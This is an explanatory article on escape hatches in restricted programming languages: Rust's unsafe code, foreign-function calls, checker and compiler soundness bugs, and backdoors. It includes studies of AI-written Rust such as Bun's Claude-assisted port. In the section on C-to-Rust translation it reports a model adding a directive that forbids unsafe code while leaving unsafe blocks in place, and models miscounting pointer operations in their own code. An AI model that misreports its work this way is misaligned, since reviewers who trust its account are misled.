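# Escape hatches in restricted programming languages: unsafe code, foreign functions and checker bugs

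## What does a restricted language promise, and how can code escape the restriction?

A restricted programming language forbids some programs so that a machine can guarantee something about all the rest. In Rust, a language for browsers, operating systems and other low-level software, the guarantee concerns memory errors. A total language guarantees that every program finishes. A proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking mathematical proofs, guarantees that nobody can prove a false theorem. All of these systems also have escape hatches, which let code get past the restrictions. Some are documented features that programmers use every day, and others are bugs.

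### Why forbid anything at all?

If a language is left unrestricted, no tool can always answer, and always correctly, whether a program written in it is safe. The simplest case is the halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops. If a tool could answer this for every program, someone could write a program that runs the tool on its own text and does the opposite of what the tool predicts, so the tool would be wrong about that program. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, unless the answer is the same for all programs. His argument combines two programs. For example, a program that may or may not stop can be followed by a few lines that square a number. The combination squares numbers only if the first part finishes, so a perfect detector of squaring programs would also solve the halting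 problem.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, so language designers choose a rule about the text such that every program that obeys it has the property they want. The compiler rejects all other programs, including some that have the property. This is unavoidable, because a rule that accepted exactly the programs with the property would answer a question that Rice showed no algorithm can answer in general.

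### Three versions of the bargain

Safe Rust is Rust written without the keyword `unsafe`. It forbids code that, as far as the compiler can tell, might use memory after the program has released it, or change data while another part of the program is relying on it. Where the compiler can't verify something in advance, such as whether a position falls within a list, it inserts a check that runs with the program. In return, the programmer gets a program free of undefined behaviour, meaning operations that the language leaves undefined and for which the compiler may produce any result. Rust's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact*, a chapter of the official guide to unsafe code, states, "No matter what, Safe Rust can't cause Undefined Behavior." The list in Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* includes references to memory that has been released, unsynchronised access to the same data from two threads,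 and a true-or-false variable that holds neither 0 nor 1.

A companion list, Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe*, covers problems that the language's guarantee leaves out, including deadlocks, memory leaks, integer overflow, and logic errors that lead to wrong results or to a program that never ends. For example, safe Rust allows a login function that accepts every password.

For total languages the classic proposal is that of Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, who wanted a language simple enough for first-year students in which every computation ends with a result. Turner's design has three rules:

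- Every built-in operation must return something for every input, so that 0/0 is 0.
- A data type may not contain functions that take that same type as their input, because such types let endless loops back in without any visible repetition.
- A function that calls itself must do so on a piece of the input it received, such as the rest of a list or one branch of a tree. Inputs are finite, so the pieces run out.

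The compiler can check all of this from the text. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, fails the third rule because it sorts two newly built lists, which aren't pieces of the original. Treesort passes and makes exactly the same comparisons, so here the programmer gives up only a familiar way of writing. Turner estimated that around 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit the rules, but found Euclid's method for greatest common divisors awkward. Nobody can ever write an interpreter for a total language in that language. Turner described the designer's choice as one between "Security" and "Universality".

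A total language doesn't guarantee that a program's result is correct or that it arrives in a practical amount of time. Turner pointed out that a refused algorithm can be made acceptable with a "sledge-hammer", a counter that starts at an upper bound on the work and falls by one at each step. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output matches its input, uses a similar counter in some of its search procedures, in one place starting at 10¹². *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) remarks that, for the user, a function that takes prohibitively long is no different from one that never ends.

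Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) take the idea furthest. In both, a theorem is a type, a proof is a program of that type, and checking a proof means type-checking the program. The language must also be total, because an endless loop could otherwise pass as a proof of anything. The system rejects any proof that its kernel, the small program that makes the final check, can't verify. In return, an accepted statement follows from the axioms, the statements that the system takes without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the statement may not be the one its author had in mind. A theorem that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order is true even if the function ignores its input and returns the empty list.

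### Soundness, and everything it rests on

The checker is the program that enforces the rules. It is sound if every program it accepts has the guaranteed property, and a soundness bug makes it accept a program it should reject. A checker that rejects good programs is annoying, but it is still sound.

*Bonsai* (Chandra and Bodik, 2017), a paper on automatically finding soundness bugs in type checkers, illustrates one with a toy language that has numbers, true-or-false values, an operation that adds one, and "if". The checker should require both branches of an "if" to have the same type, but the paper leaves that rule out, and the checker uses the type of the first branch. A program can then add one to the result of an "if" whose first branch is a number and whose second is "true". The checker accepts this program because it treats the result as a number. If the program takes the second branch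 when it runs, it tries to add one to "true" and crashes. In real languages the missing rule is harder to spot. Chandra and Bodik note that soundness bugs often come from combinations of features that are fine on their own, and that some went unnoticed for many years.

A sound checker isn't enough, however, because other software produces the machine code that runs. The trusted computing base is all the components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The term comes from computer security, and the glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes hardware and firmware as well as software.

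For example, a small login program in safe Rust reads a name and a password, looks up the stored record, compares the password with it, and returns yes or no. Its author has switched on `forbid(unsafe_code)`, a setting that makes the compiler reject any unsafe code in the author's own files.

The first place the guarantee can be lost is in code the author didn't write. Reading text and looking up a record both call Rust's standard library, much of which uses unsafe code internally. The setting in the author's files doesn't apply to that code. People have checked it by hand, generally with rigour according to the official guide, but the compiler hasn't proved it correct.

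If the checker has a soundness bug and the login program triggers it, the program may contain a memory error even though every line is safe Rust.

The compiler can then miscompile the program, turning correct source into machine code that does something else. Even CompCert, which has a correctness proof, has had such bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé describe one in a variant of CompCert, where the compiler chose the instruction "nand" but wrote its opposite, "and", into the output. Few programs need "nand", so the bug turned up only when the developers compiled randomly generated programs. The bug lay outside the proof, which covers the compiler only up to a data structure describing the instructions. The proof doesn't cover the routine that prints this structure as text, or the assembler and linker that turn the text into machine code and join it to the libraries. CompCert borrows the assembler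 and linker from other toolchains.

When the login program starts, it relies on the language's runtime, which is the support code that every compiled program needs, and on the operating system and the processor beneath it. The runtime or the operating system supplies the memory allocator, which hands out memory on request. If the allocator gives the same piece of memory to two parts of the program at once, the stored password record and the user's input may overwrite each other, and no check in the Rust code can detect it.

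How long this chain is depends on what one wants to trust. *Trust*, a chapter of an online guide to Lean's type checker, separates proofs from running programs and reproduces an itemised list by Mario Carneiro for each. For a proof, exported and checked separately, the main items are the logic, the checker, and the machine and system software underneath. The compiler isn't among them. Neither are tactics, the helper programs that search for proofs, since whatever they come up with still has to pass the kernel. Running a compiled Lean program adds the Lean compiler, the C compiler behind it, and every place where a library swaps a Lean definition for faster code in another language. (Carneiro's list gets as far as cosmic rays.)

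Experience with the CompCert compiler suggests that its proofs are its most reliable part. None of the problems that Monniaux and Boulmé found were in the verified code, and most were in the unverified final stage, which expands and prints instructions. They rightly caution against generalizing from one project, but the pattern is to be expected, since mistakes can survive in code that isn't checked.

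### Declared and undeclared hatches

Some of the gaps in that chain are deliberate. A language that allowed no exceptions to its rules could hardly interact with an operating system, so designers provide declared escape hatches, which are marked by a word in the source text.

| System | Declared hatch | What to search for |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | Blocks where the programmer, not the compiler, answers for memory safety | `unsafe` |
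| Rust | Calls to code in another language, through the foreign-function interface (FFI) | `extern` |
| OCaml, the language that CompCert's proved code becomes before compilation | A cast that treats a value as any type whatever | `Obj.magic` |
| Rocq | Statements accepted without proof | `Axiom` |
| Rocq | A switch that turns off the termination check | `Unset Guard Checking` |
| Lean | A placeholder for a missing proof | `sorry` |
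| Lean | A switch that makes Lean skip the kernel's check | `debug.skipKernelTC` |

Undeclared hatches are bugs in the checker, compiler or runtime. Code that uses one looks like any other code, so a text search finds most of the declared hatches but none of the undeclared ones.

A text search can miss escape hatches for several reasons. It has to cover every library the program uses, and people tend to search only their own files. When Rocq translates a program into OCaml, it inserts `Obj.magic` in places where nobody typed it. In Lean, a theorem can show the editor's tick marks even though a result it depends on ends in `sorry`, and a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean is processing a file, can add a theorem without passing it to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference, the `unsafe` marker on Lean's own functions doesn't show whether somebody could use them dishonestly.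 Where the system has a command or tool that reports escape hatches, using it is better than searching the text. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, including the one that `sorry` leaves, and Rocq's separate proof checker can list the termination checks that somebody switched off.

Code that uses an escape hatch isn't necessarily wrong. In Rust, a piece of unsafe code is "sound" if no safe code that uses it can cause undefined behaviour, and "unsound" otherwise. The `unsafe` keyword shows readers where to look, but somebody has to read the code to find out whether it is sound.

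### Accident and intent

Backdoors are distinct from flaws, but definitions differ on what separates them. NIST's glossary defines a *backdoor* as an undocumented way into a computer system and doesn't mention purpose. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* makes purpose central, defining a backdoor as an intentional construct that undermines the security users expect by exposing functions or information that should be off limits. It divides a backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. In the simplest case, a hard-coded password, these are the login prompt, a comparison with a fixed string, the code that then skips the normal check, and the session the intruder ends up in. Such a backdoor can be written entirely in safe Rust, without an escape hatch.

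The definition that includes intent is the useful one, because it separates a backdoor from an ordinary mistake, but it is hard to apply. A write past the end of a buffer in an unsafe block looks the same whether its author slipped or meant it, and Thomas and Francillon call a backdoor "deniable" when the responsibility is unclear. Sometimes the circumstances reveal intent. In 2024 it came out that someone working under a pseudonym had planted a backdoor in xz, a compression tool for Linux, that let the holder of a secret key take over a machine that accepted remote logins. *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection* (Brechelmacher, Ničković and colleagues, 2025) considers the intent clear in that case. The mechanism was in a binary file added to the library during the build, so analysing the library's source code would not have revealed it. The paper finds intent less clear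 in an attack on Apple devices that chained four previously unknown flaws, and it leaves the question of intent to forensics and the law.

How much an undeclared hatch matters also depends on the author's intent. Rocq's official list of critical bugs grades them partly by whether someone could exploit them by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé make the same distinction when they assess CompCert. They assume that its designers wouldn't deliberately write code to trigger a bug in the proof checker, and they think it highly unlikely that anyone would do so by mistake and get it past both inspection and testing. Their reasoning seems right for honest authors, but it offers very little assurance against an author who goes looking for the bug. The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for "honest" and "malicious" proofs, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

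## What does an unsafe block switch off, and how much unsafe code do AI systems write?

Rust's `unsafe` keyword switches off less than its name suggests. According to Rust's official textbook, it permits five things that safe code may not do:

- Follow a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address that the compiler doesn't keep track of.
- Call a function whose author marked it unsafe.
- Read or change a global variable that any part of the program can modify.
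- Implement an unsafe trait, which is a promise about a type that the compiler can't check, for example that several threads may share it.
- Read a field of a union, a piece of memory that the program can interpret as one of several types.

The compiler still checks everything else, including types and lifetimes (how long a reference to a piece of data stays valid). O'Reilly's *Unsafe Code*, a chapter of a Rust handbook, notes that ordinary list access also keeps its bounds check. *Unsafe for work*, a programming tutorial, gives the example of a function that cuts a list in two and returns a writable reference to each half. The compiler's borrow checker, which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, rejects the function because it can't tell that the halves don't overlap. Putting the rejected line inside an unsafe block produces the same error. A programmer who wants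 this function has to build the halves from raw pointers, which the borrow checker doesn't track.

### Why the damage isn't confined to the block

An unsafe operation is correct only if certain conditions hold, and the code that ensures them is usually outside the unsafe block. The function below, adapted from an example in Rust's *Working with Unsafe*, looks up one item in a list of bytes.

```rust
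fn read_at(list: &[u8], i: usize) -> Option<u8> {
    if i >= list.len() {
        return None;
    }
    Some(unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(i) })
}
```

`get_unchecked` fetches an item without a bounds check. The function is sound because the test above the call rejects every position outside the list. If somebody changes `>=` to `>`, a request for position 5 in a list of five items passes the test, even though the last position is 4. The function then reads the memory after the list, which is undefined behaviour. The edit changes only safe code, so the compiler reports no error, and a reviewer who looks only at changes to unsafe blocks will miss it.

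The mistake can be much further from the unsafe code when a data structure keeps its own records. Rust's growable list, `Vec`, records how many items it holds and how many it has room for. When the two numbers are equal, `Vec` obtains more memory before adding an item. The official guide gives the example of a one-line safe method that raises the second number without obtaining any memory. If a list holds four items and has room for four, calling this method changes the second number to five. The next addition then doesn't obtain more memory, and an unsafe write lands past the end of the list's space. The unsafe code can't guard against this because it can't check how much memory the list really has.

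Privacy keeps this from spreading through the whole program. The two records are private to the module (the unit of source code) that defines `Vec`, so nobody outside that module can write such a method. The blog post *The Scope of Unsafe* (2016) therefore places the limit of an unsafe block's effects at the next abstraction boundary. It also corrects the belief, common at the time even among academic researchers, that a crash in a Rust program must come from a bug inside an unsafe block. Anyone who reviews unsafe code has to read the module around it, which may be very long even if the unsafe block is only one line.

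### Soundness behind a safe interface

Sound unsafe code has to withstand any safe code that uses it, so whoever writes a safe function is responsible for every possible use of it. In C, as *RUDRA* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out, nobody blames the standard printing function for crashing when a caller passes it a bad pointer, but in Rust the same crash would be the library's fault.

The duty extends to uses the author never thought of. Bae and colleagues give the example of a function that releases its argument twice. Releasing a number twice is harmless because a number owns no memory, but releasing a list twice corrupts memory. Since the function accepts any type, it is unsound even if all its existing callers pass numbers.

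*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first machine-checked proof that this arrangement can work. The standard way to prove a language safe is to show that its typing rules preserve safety at every step, but this doesn't cover unsafe code, which goes outside those rules. *RustBelt* instead gives each type a meaning, stated in logic. For a growable list, the meaning would include the requirement that the recorded capacity matches the memory the list owns. A library's declared types are then justified if its code satisfies their meanings, whatever operations it uses internally. The one-line method described above would fail this test, although the compiler accepts it.

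The proof, which the team checked in Rocq, has three parts:

1. Rust's typing rules respect the meanings of the types.
2. A complete program that respects those meanings never causes undefined behaviour.
3. For each library with unsafe code inside, a separate proof shows that the library lives up to the meaning of its interface.

Jung and colleagues proved the first two parts once and for all, and the third for about ten library components, including locks, shared pointers and the function that starts a new thread. Their result is that a program is safe if all its unsafe code is in libraries that somebody has verified in this way, but most libraries have no such proof.

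The proof also concerns a model of Rust rather than the real compiler's input. The model leaves out traits and the more complicated ways processors reorder memory accesses, and the team translated the libraries into it by hand. It also omits the clean-up after a "panic", Rust's term for an unrecoverable error, according to Jung's announcement of the work, *RustBelt* (2017). Even so, building the model exposed a previously unknown bug in the standard library's lock.

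*RustHornBelt* (2022) extended the method from memory safety to proofs that functions return the right results, covering interfaces such as `Vec`. *VerusBelt* (2026) extended it to a soundness proof for a large part of Verus, a tool for verifying both safe and unsafe Rust. In each case, someone still has to write a specification and a proof for the unsafe code.

### How unsafe code goes wrong in practice

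Without such proofs, unsafe code depends on people getting it right. In *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 186 memory-safety bugs reported by the end of 2020 and worked out the cause of each by hand. Most came from Rust's public database of security advisories, and the rest came from a list of bugs found by automated testing, the Rust project's issue tracker and five popular projects. Third-party libraries accounted for 142 of the bugs, the standard library for 33, finished programs for 10 and the compiler for one. All except the compiler bug required unsafe code somewhere.

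Xu and colleagues conclude that Rust has kept its promise to prevent memory errors in code that doesn't use unsafe blocks. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they took only library bugs from the Rust project's tracker. By their count, the tracker then held more than 200 soundness issues, most of them assigned to the compiler team, and such bugs can cause memory errors without any unsafe code.

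The study is more informative about how unsafe code fails. The root cause of 69 bugs was an ordinary mistake, such as a missing bounds check, that unsafe code turned into a memory error. The other causes are more specific to Rust. Another 35 bugs involved Rust's automatic release of memory. In one, an unsafe block builds a list out of memory that belongs to a temporary string. When the function ends, Rust releases the string, and the caller is left with a list whose memory has been freed. Another 52 bugs came from code that works with many types, such as a container whose author declared it safe to share between threads without requiring its contents to be safe to share too.

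Many of the bugs were mild, in that safe code could cause a memory error through an interface but no known program did. Among the bugs listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the researchers found no obvious case of a flaw spreading from a library into a program that used it. They did find one in a networking library they had picked themselves.

Bae and colleagues looked for unreported bugs with their tool, Rudra, which searches unsafe code for three patterns of error. In one, a library leaves data half-changed while it calls a user-supplied function. If that function panics, Rust's clean-up code runs on the half-changed data. The RustBelt model left out this clean-up after a panic. Rudra found a bug of this kind in the standard library's text-handling code.

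The team ran Rudra on all 43,000 packages that Rust's public registry held in July 2020. The run took 6.5 hours, and Rudra could analyse about 33,000 of the packages. The team found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs in 145 packages. The resulting 112 advisories made up just over half of all memory-safety bugs in Rust's advisory database since 2016. Two of the bugs were in the standard library and one was in the compiler, despite expert authors and extensive review. On average, the bugs had existed for more than three years.

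About half of Rudra's reports were real bugs at its strictest setting, and between 16% and 26% were at its loosest. Those rates are workable when a person can review about 150 reports an hour. Two standard testing methods missed bugs that Rudra found. Fuzzers, which feed a program random input, ran for a day on six affected packages and found none of the eight bugs there. Miri, an interpreter that watches for undefined behaviour while a program runs, found none of nine bugs in another set of six packages. Both methods run the code with particular types, but many of these bugs appear only when someone uses the library with a type its tests didn't include. The 264 bugs are a minimum because Rudra checks for only three patterns.

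Bae and colleagues report that 25–30% of packages use unsafe code directly. In a newer count from May 2024, the Rust Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, found the `unsafe` keyword in 24,362 of about 127,000 packages with significant code, or 19%, and found that 34% call directly into a package that uses it. The two counts may have treated small or empty packages differently, so the lower figure doesn't prove a decline.

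### The same hatch in other languages

Other safe languages have similar features, though few use them as heavily as Rust. In Haskell, a function's type normally shows whether it can access files or change memory. Programmers can use `unsafePerformIO` to hide such actions in code whose type doesn't show them, and can misuse it to treat a value of one type as another.

Safe Haskell, a mode of the main Haskell compiler, deals with other people's code more thoroughly than Rust, whose compiler has no equivalent. It classifies modules as safe, trustworthy or unsafe. A safe module may import only safe and trustworthy ones. A trustworthy module may use unsafe features internally, but its author vouches that its interface is safe, and users can choose which authors to trust.

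In OCaml, a module's interface doesn't show whether the module uses `Obj.magic`. Java has long had an internal class, `sun.misc.Unsafe`, that reads and writes raw memory. Many popular libraries came to depend on it, and Java's maintainers began phasing out its memory functions in 2024. Go programmers must import the `unsafe` package to use raw pointers, so a file's imports show whether it uses them. Badly synchronised threads can still corrupt memory in Go without that import.

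### Bun's AI-written port

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and they kept having to fix memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude, made by Bun's owner Anthropic, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. About 64 instances of Claude worked at a time, and two other instances reviewed each piece of code. According to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely), the models were instructed not to use raw pointers merely to avoid borrow checker errors.

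Bun (2026) published an audit of the port a week after it entered Bun's main codebase and before any release contained it. The audit counted 13,365 unsafe blocks, two-thirds of which came from performance, habits carried over from Zig, and calls into C and C++. It classed about 9,300 blocks as removable and about 4,000 as permanent. A block counted as removable only if its replacement would leave safe code unable to cause undefined behaviour in a released build, so a wrapper that merely hides an assumption didn't qualify. Most of the blocks that came from Zig habits can be removed, but most calls into foreign code have to stay, preferably behind a wrapper.

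The audit's more serious finding is that, outside those blocks, the port declares some functions safe even though safe code could cause undefined behaviour by calling them. Correcting these functions is the first of eight recommended steps, and it doesn't change the number of unsafe blocks.

An AI system generated the audit, which matters more for some figures than for others. Anyone can reproduce the total with a single text search. The split between removable and permanent blocks is less certain. Two classifiers judged blocks independently, and a third process settled their disagreements by checking the code, but they did this block by block for only the four largest of 15 patterns. The figures for the other patterns are estimates. For the faulty safe functions, the published data gives "claimed" sequences of calls that would trigger the fault. The figure of 9,300 is best read as a plan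 of work.

Seven weeks later, on July 8, 2026, the total had hardly changed. Sumner reported about 13,000 unsafe keywords, covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or about 3.5%. Most of the blocks (78%) contain only one line, typically a pointer that came from C++ or a call into a C library.

Sumner defends the port by saying that it deliberately follows the Zig original closely so that the team can recognise its own code. Sumner adds that Zig "had no greppable unsafe keyword", meaning that the unsafe operations were already there but nobody could search for them. Sumner expects the number to fall as the team rewrites the code in a more natural Rust style, though never to the level of a project without C and C++ libraries.

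This defence is right that unsafe operations are now easier to see, because Rust confines them to marked places, whereas any line of the Zig version could have contained one. The change has already prevented at least one memory error. The port carried over an off-by-one mistake from Zig and used a wrong constant that let real projects trigger it. Rust's bounds check stopped the program. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had such checks switched off, so they would have written past the end of a list.

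The defence is weaker as an argument that a faithful copy is as correct as its original. Rust's compiler assumes that while one part of a program holds an exclusive reference to some data, no other part touches that data. Zig makes no such assumption about its ordinary pointers. A Rust port that faithfully reproduces the sharing in a correct Zig program can therefore have undefined behaviour. One of the two largest patterns in the audit was converting a shared reference into an exclusive one, where this problem would be expected.

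A bug that Claude's reviewers caught before the merge shows that the `unsafe` keyword may not help a reader much. The new code passed memory to a C library that needed it until later, but Rust freed it immediately. The compiler accepted the code, and Sumner's condensed listing of the faulty lines doesn't contain `unsafe`.

Since the merge, the Bun team has run Miri on a growing part of the code and has fuzzed all of Bun's parsers continuously. By July the fuzzer had executed the parsers 100 billion times, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Both methods missed the bugs that Rudra found, but that probably matters less for Bun, which is mostly an application that uses its own code with known types. The bugs Rudra found tend to be in libraries meant to work with types that the libraries' developers have never seen.

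### Why other studies find so much less

Two studies from 2026 measured AI translation from C to Rust. The first, *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used C solutions to 104 programming-contest problems. It compared plain requests to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with the paper's own system, also called AdaTrans, which passes compiler errors and repair advice back to the same model. The study also ran c2rust, which translates C to Rust by fixed rules.

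| Method | Programs with unsafe blocks | Lines inside unsafe blocks | Programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, plain request | 1.05% | under 0.1% | 25% of single attempts |
| AdaTrans | 1.19% | under 0.1% | 81% |
| c2rust | 100% | 97.94% | 96% |

The rule-based translator keeps C's way of handling memory and marks nearly everything unsafe, so its programs work but gain almost nothing from Rust's guarantee. The model rewrites the program in Rust's own style, so its translations are safer but more often wrong.

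The nature of the task seems to explain AdaTrans's low rate of unsafe code better than the repair advice, which Liu and colleagues credit. In their own figures, the same model did just as well without the advice. A contest program reads and prints text, and it doesn't have to call C libraries or share memory with a JavaScript engine. AdaTrans produced exactly one unsafe program in each run. The recurring case was a problem whose C solution kept its tables in global variables, and the model copied that arrangement. On another problem the model began the same way, and it passed the tables as ordinary arguments only after AdaTrans had twice discarded its work and started again. Copying the structure of the original is also a major source of unsafe code in Bun, where there is far more structure to copy.

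*LLM4C2Rust* (Bedell, Siavash and Moin, 2026) used more realistic programs: seven standard Unix tools, such as `cat` and `tail`, of 333 to 2,205 lines each. Three OpenAI models first translated each tool with unsafe code allowed, then revised the result to make it safer, using extracts from Rust's documentation. GPT-4o's revisions cut the unsafe lines from 97 to 2 in `cat` and from 72 to 19 in `tail`. Revisions by the smaller o3-mini increased them from 52 to 66 in `cat` and added 12 to `pwd`, whose first version had none.

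The researchers also asked the models to count the raw-pointer operations in their own code, and compared the answers with a count based on compiler messages. For the first version of `tail`, GPT-4o's count was 25, but the compiler-based count was 34. For the same tool, by o3-mini's count, its revision reduced the number from 29 to 14, but the compiler-based count rose from 3 to 14.

The models' counts are unreliable, but so is the compiler-based count they were compared with. The main compiler message it relies on appears only when an unsafe operation is outside an unsafe block. The count therefore misses any pointer operation that the model had correctly put inside an unsafe block, so some of the models' higher figures may have been correct.

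In the same study, the o3-mini model often added a directive that forbids unsafe code but left unsafe blocks in the program. This observation doesn't depend on that count. Rust's compiler rejects the combination, but a person or a second model who only reads the file could easily believe the directive. It is safer to check for unsafe code with the compiler or a script than to rely on the model that wrote the program.

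### What bans and counts achieve

The `forbid(unsafe_code)` setting bans unsafe code throughout a package, and code inside the package can't override it. (A milder setting, `deny`, allows exceptions.) The ban is useful for generated code because it keeps the five unsafe operations out of everything the model wrote, and nobody has to trust the model's description of its work. If the contest programs are representative, the ban would reject only about one in a hundred small, self-contained programs. Bun can't adopt it everywhere because thousands of its unsafe blocks have to stay, but a project like that can move its unsafe code into a few packages and ban it in the others. A proposal under discussion in September 2026 on Rust Internals, the language's design forum, would restrict unsafe code to named modules within a package.

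As in the login program, the ban doesn't cover libraries. Xu and colleagues describe how one library function wrongly declared safe can bring a memory error into a program that forbids unsafe code. A ban also doesn't stop a model from suppressing compiler errors in other ways. Liu and colleagues mention `Box::leak`, which removes a lifetime error by never releasing the memory. It is safe Rust, but in a long-running program it can use up memory until the program fails.

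Counts of unsafe code also depend on the unit. When GPT-4o revised its translation of the tool `split`, the number of unsafe blocks rose from 5 to 7 while the number of lines inside them fell from 99 to 19, so either figure alone would mislead. A small count doesn't rule out bugs. Among the 30 most popular packages in which Rudra found bugs, three used unsafe code only once.

A count of unsafe blocks becomes even less informative once someone has to reduce it. The easiest way is to move an unchecked operation into a helper function and declare the helper safe. Every caller can then drop its own unsafe block, the total falls, and the compiler accepts the result whether or not the helper is safe. If it isn't, the program is harder to review than before, because nothing warns the reader where the helper is called. It therefore matters that Bun's audit did not count such wrappers as fixes. Anyone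 who asks a model to reduce unsafe code needs the same rule, and a reviewer to check the functions the model newly declares safe.

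## What happens to the guarantees when a program calls code in another language?

Most of the calls into C and C++ in Bun's Rust port have to stay, and few large programs can avoid such calls. Rust's compiler doesn't check the foreign code, so a program that calls C keeps Rust's guarantees only if the programmer has described the C code correctly and that code has no memory errors.

### From declaration to call

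Suppose a C library has a function that counts the spaces in a piece of text. A Rust programmer could use it like this:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn count_spaces(text: *const u8, len: usize) -> i32;
}

pub fn spaces(text: &[u8]) -> i32 {
    unsafe { count_spaces(text.as_ptr(), text.len()) }
}
```

The declaration in the first three lines gives the function's name, the types of its two inputs (the address of the text and its length) and the type of its result. The `"C"` selects a calling convention, the rules for where the caller puts each input and where it finds the result. On a 64-bit Linux PC, for example, the address goes into one processor register and the length into another, and the result comes back in a third. The compiler produces instructions that follow these rules but leaves the function's own address blank. The linker then finds `count_spaces` in the compiled library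 and fills in the address.

Neither the Rust compiler nor the linker compares the declaration with the C function. The compiler doesn't read C, and the C source may not even be available. The linker only matches names, so the program still builds if the declaration is wrong.

*A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich, 2024) describes a library that declared an input as a 32-bit integer when the C function expected an integer as wide as a memory address. On a 64-bit machine, the C function reads 64 bits, and some calling conventions allow the upper 32 to hold any value.

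Programmers can avoid many such mistakes by generating declarations from the library's header, the file that lists its functions and types. But headers can be wrong too. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) gives an example from V8, Google's JavaScript engine. According to V8's C++ header, a text search returns either an object or nothing. But when the search finds no match, V8 returns a null value labelled as an object. If a Rust program treats this value as an object and calls one of its functions, the program crashes, although it contains no unsafe code.

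Calls to foreign code remain a problem even with a verified compiler. CompCert's proof assumes that every outside function follows the same calling convention as CompCert's own output, and it doesn't cover calls into CompCert's code from functions compiled by another compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that the CompCert manual's list of differences from other compilers is based on human analysis rather than proof.

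### Who owns the memory

A correct declaration still leaves out most of what a Rust programmer needs to know. *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) lists what a programmer writing a safe wrapper has to find out about each C pointer: whether its holder must free the memory, whether it may be null, whether other code may use the memory at the same time, and whether it points to one object or many. C's types record little of this, so the programmer has to look in the documentation or the code, and the answers sometimes depend on a run-time setting.

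Releasing memory is a common problem. Rust and C may use different allocators, and allocating memory with one and releasing it with the other can be undefined behaviour. McCormack and colleagues found a wrapper that stored a string allocated by C in a Rust type that releases its contents automatically. There was no immediate fix because the C library had no function for releasing the string.

The wrapper must also express how long memory stays valid. In an example from Momeu and Sen, the Rust package `ssh2` wraps a C library for remote logins. One of its functions returns text that, according to its Rust type, stays valid as long as the login session does, but the C library frees the text the next time the program calls that function. A program that calls it twice and then prints the first result reads freed memory, even with `forbid(unsafe_code)` switched on. If the function required exclusive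 access to the session, the borrow checker would reject the second call while the first result was still in use.

### Running both languages under one interpreter

Miri, an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour in Rust programs, can't detect errors inside C code. McCormack and colleagues therefore built MiriLLI, which joins Miri to LLI, an interpreter for the intermediate code that the Clang compiler produces from C and C++. When a Rust program calls a C function, MiriLLI converts the inputs, LLI runs the function while the Rust code is paused, and MiriLLI converts the result back. LLI passes every memory operation to Miri, so the same records and checks cover both languages. MiriLLI also reports an error when a value's size differs between the two languages, but it doesn't detect a wrong type of the right size.

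The team started with Rust's whole public registry as of September 2023 and ended up with 9,130 tests from 957 libraries that called foreign code the tool could run. The tests revealed 46 distinct faults in 37 libraries.

| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and access | 24 | C writes to data that Rust passed as read-only |
| Types and initialisation | 12 | A declaration omits the C function's return value |
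| Allocation | 10 | Rust allocates a string for a C call and never releases it |

Half of the faults appeared while C or C++ code was running, but only three had to be fixed there. The other 43 had to be fixed in the Rust code or the declarations. So in most cases the foreign code worked as intended, and the Rust side had broken either the foreign code's rules or Rust's own.

One such fault was in `flate2`, a compression library that the Rust project maintains and that had over 130,000 downloads a day. The Rust code creates a record describing the data stream and passes its address to a C function, which saves the address. Later, the Rust code changes the record through an exclusive reference, and the C code then reads the record through the saved address. Sharing the record this way is normal in C, but it breaks the exclusivity that Rust's compiler relies on.

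The severity of these faults is less clear. Seventeen of them break Tree Borrows, a proposed set of rules about which pointers may access a piece of memory. Rust hasn't formally adopted any such rules, and Momeu and Sen note that violations don't corrupt memory with current compilers. Nine more faults are memory leaks, which Rust's guarantee doesn't cover. By December 2024, maintainers had confirmed and fixed 28 of the 46, and nobody had identified any as a security vulnerability. But the search was far from complete, because 61% of the tests stopped at an operation the tool didn't support and another 10% ran out of time.

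Faults in wrappers can affect many packages besides the ones that contain them. Only 2.1% of the packages in the registry declared a foreign function, but 10.4% depended directly on a package that did. *Friend or Foe Inside?* (Gülmez, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that more than 72% of packages depend on at least one wrapper of foreign code, which presumably includes indirect dependence.

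### Testing wrappers with programs their authors didn't expect

MiriLLI ran tests written by the libraries' own developers, who tend to use their libraries correctly. Momeu and Sen instead had AI agents read the Rust code and the foreign code it calls, look for rules that the wrapper's types don't fully express, and write programs that break those rules.

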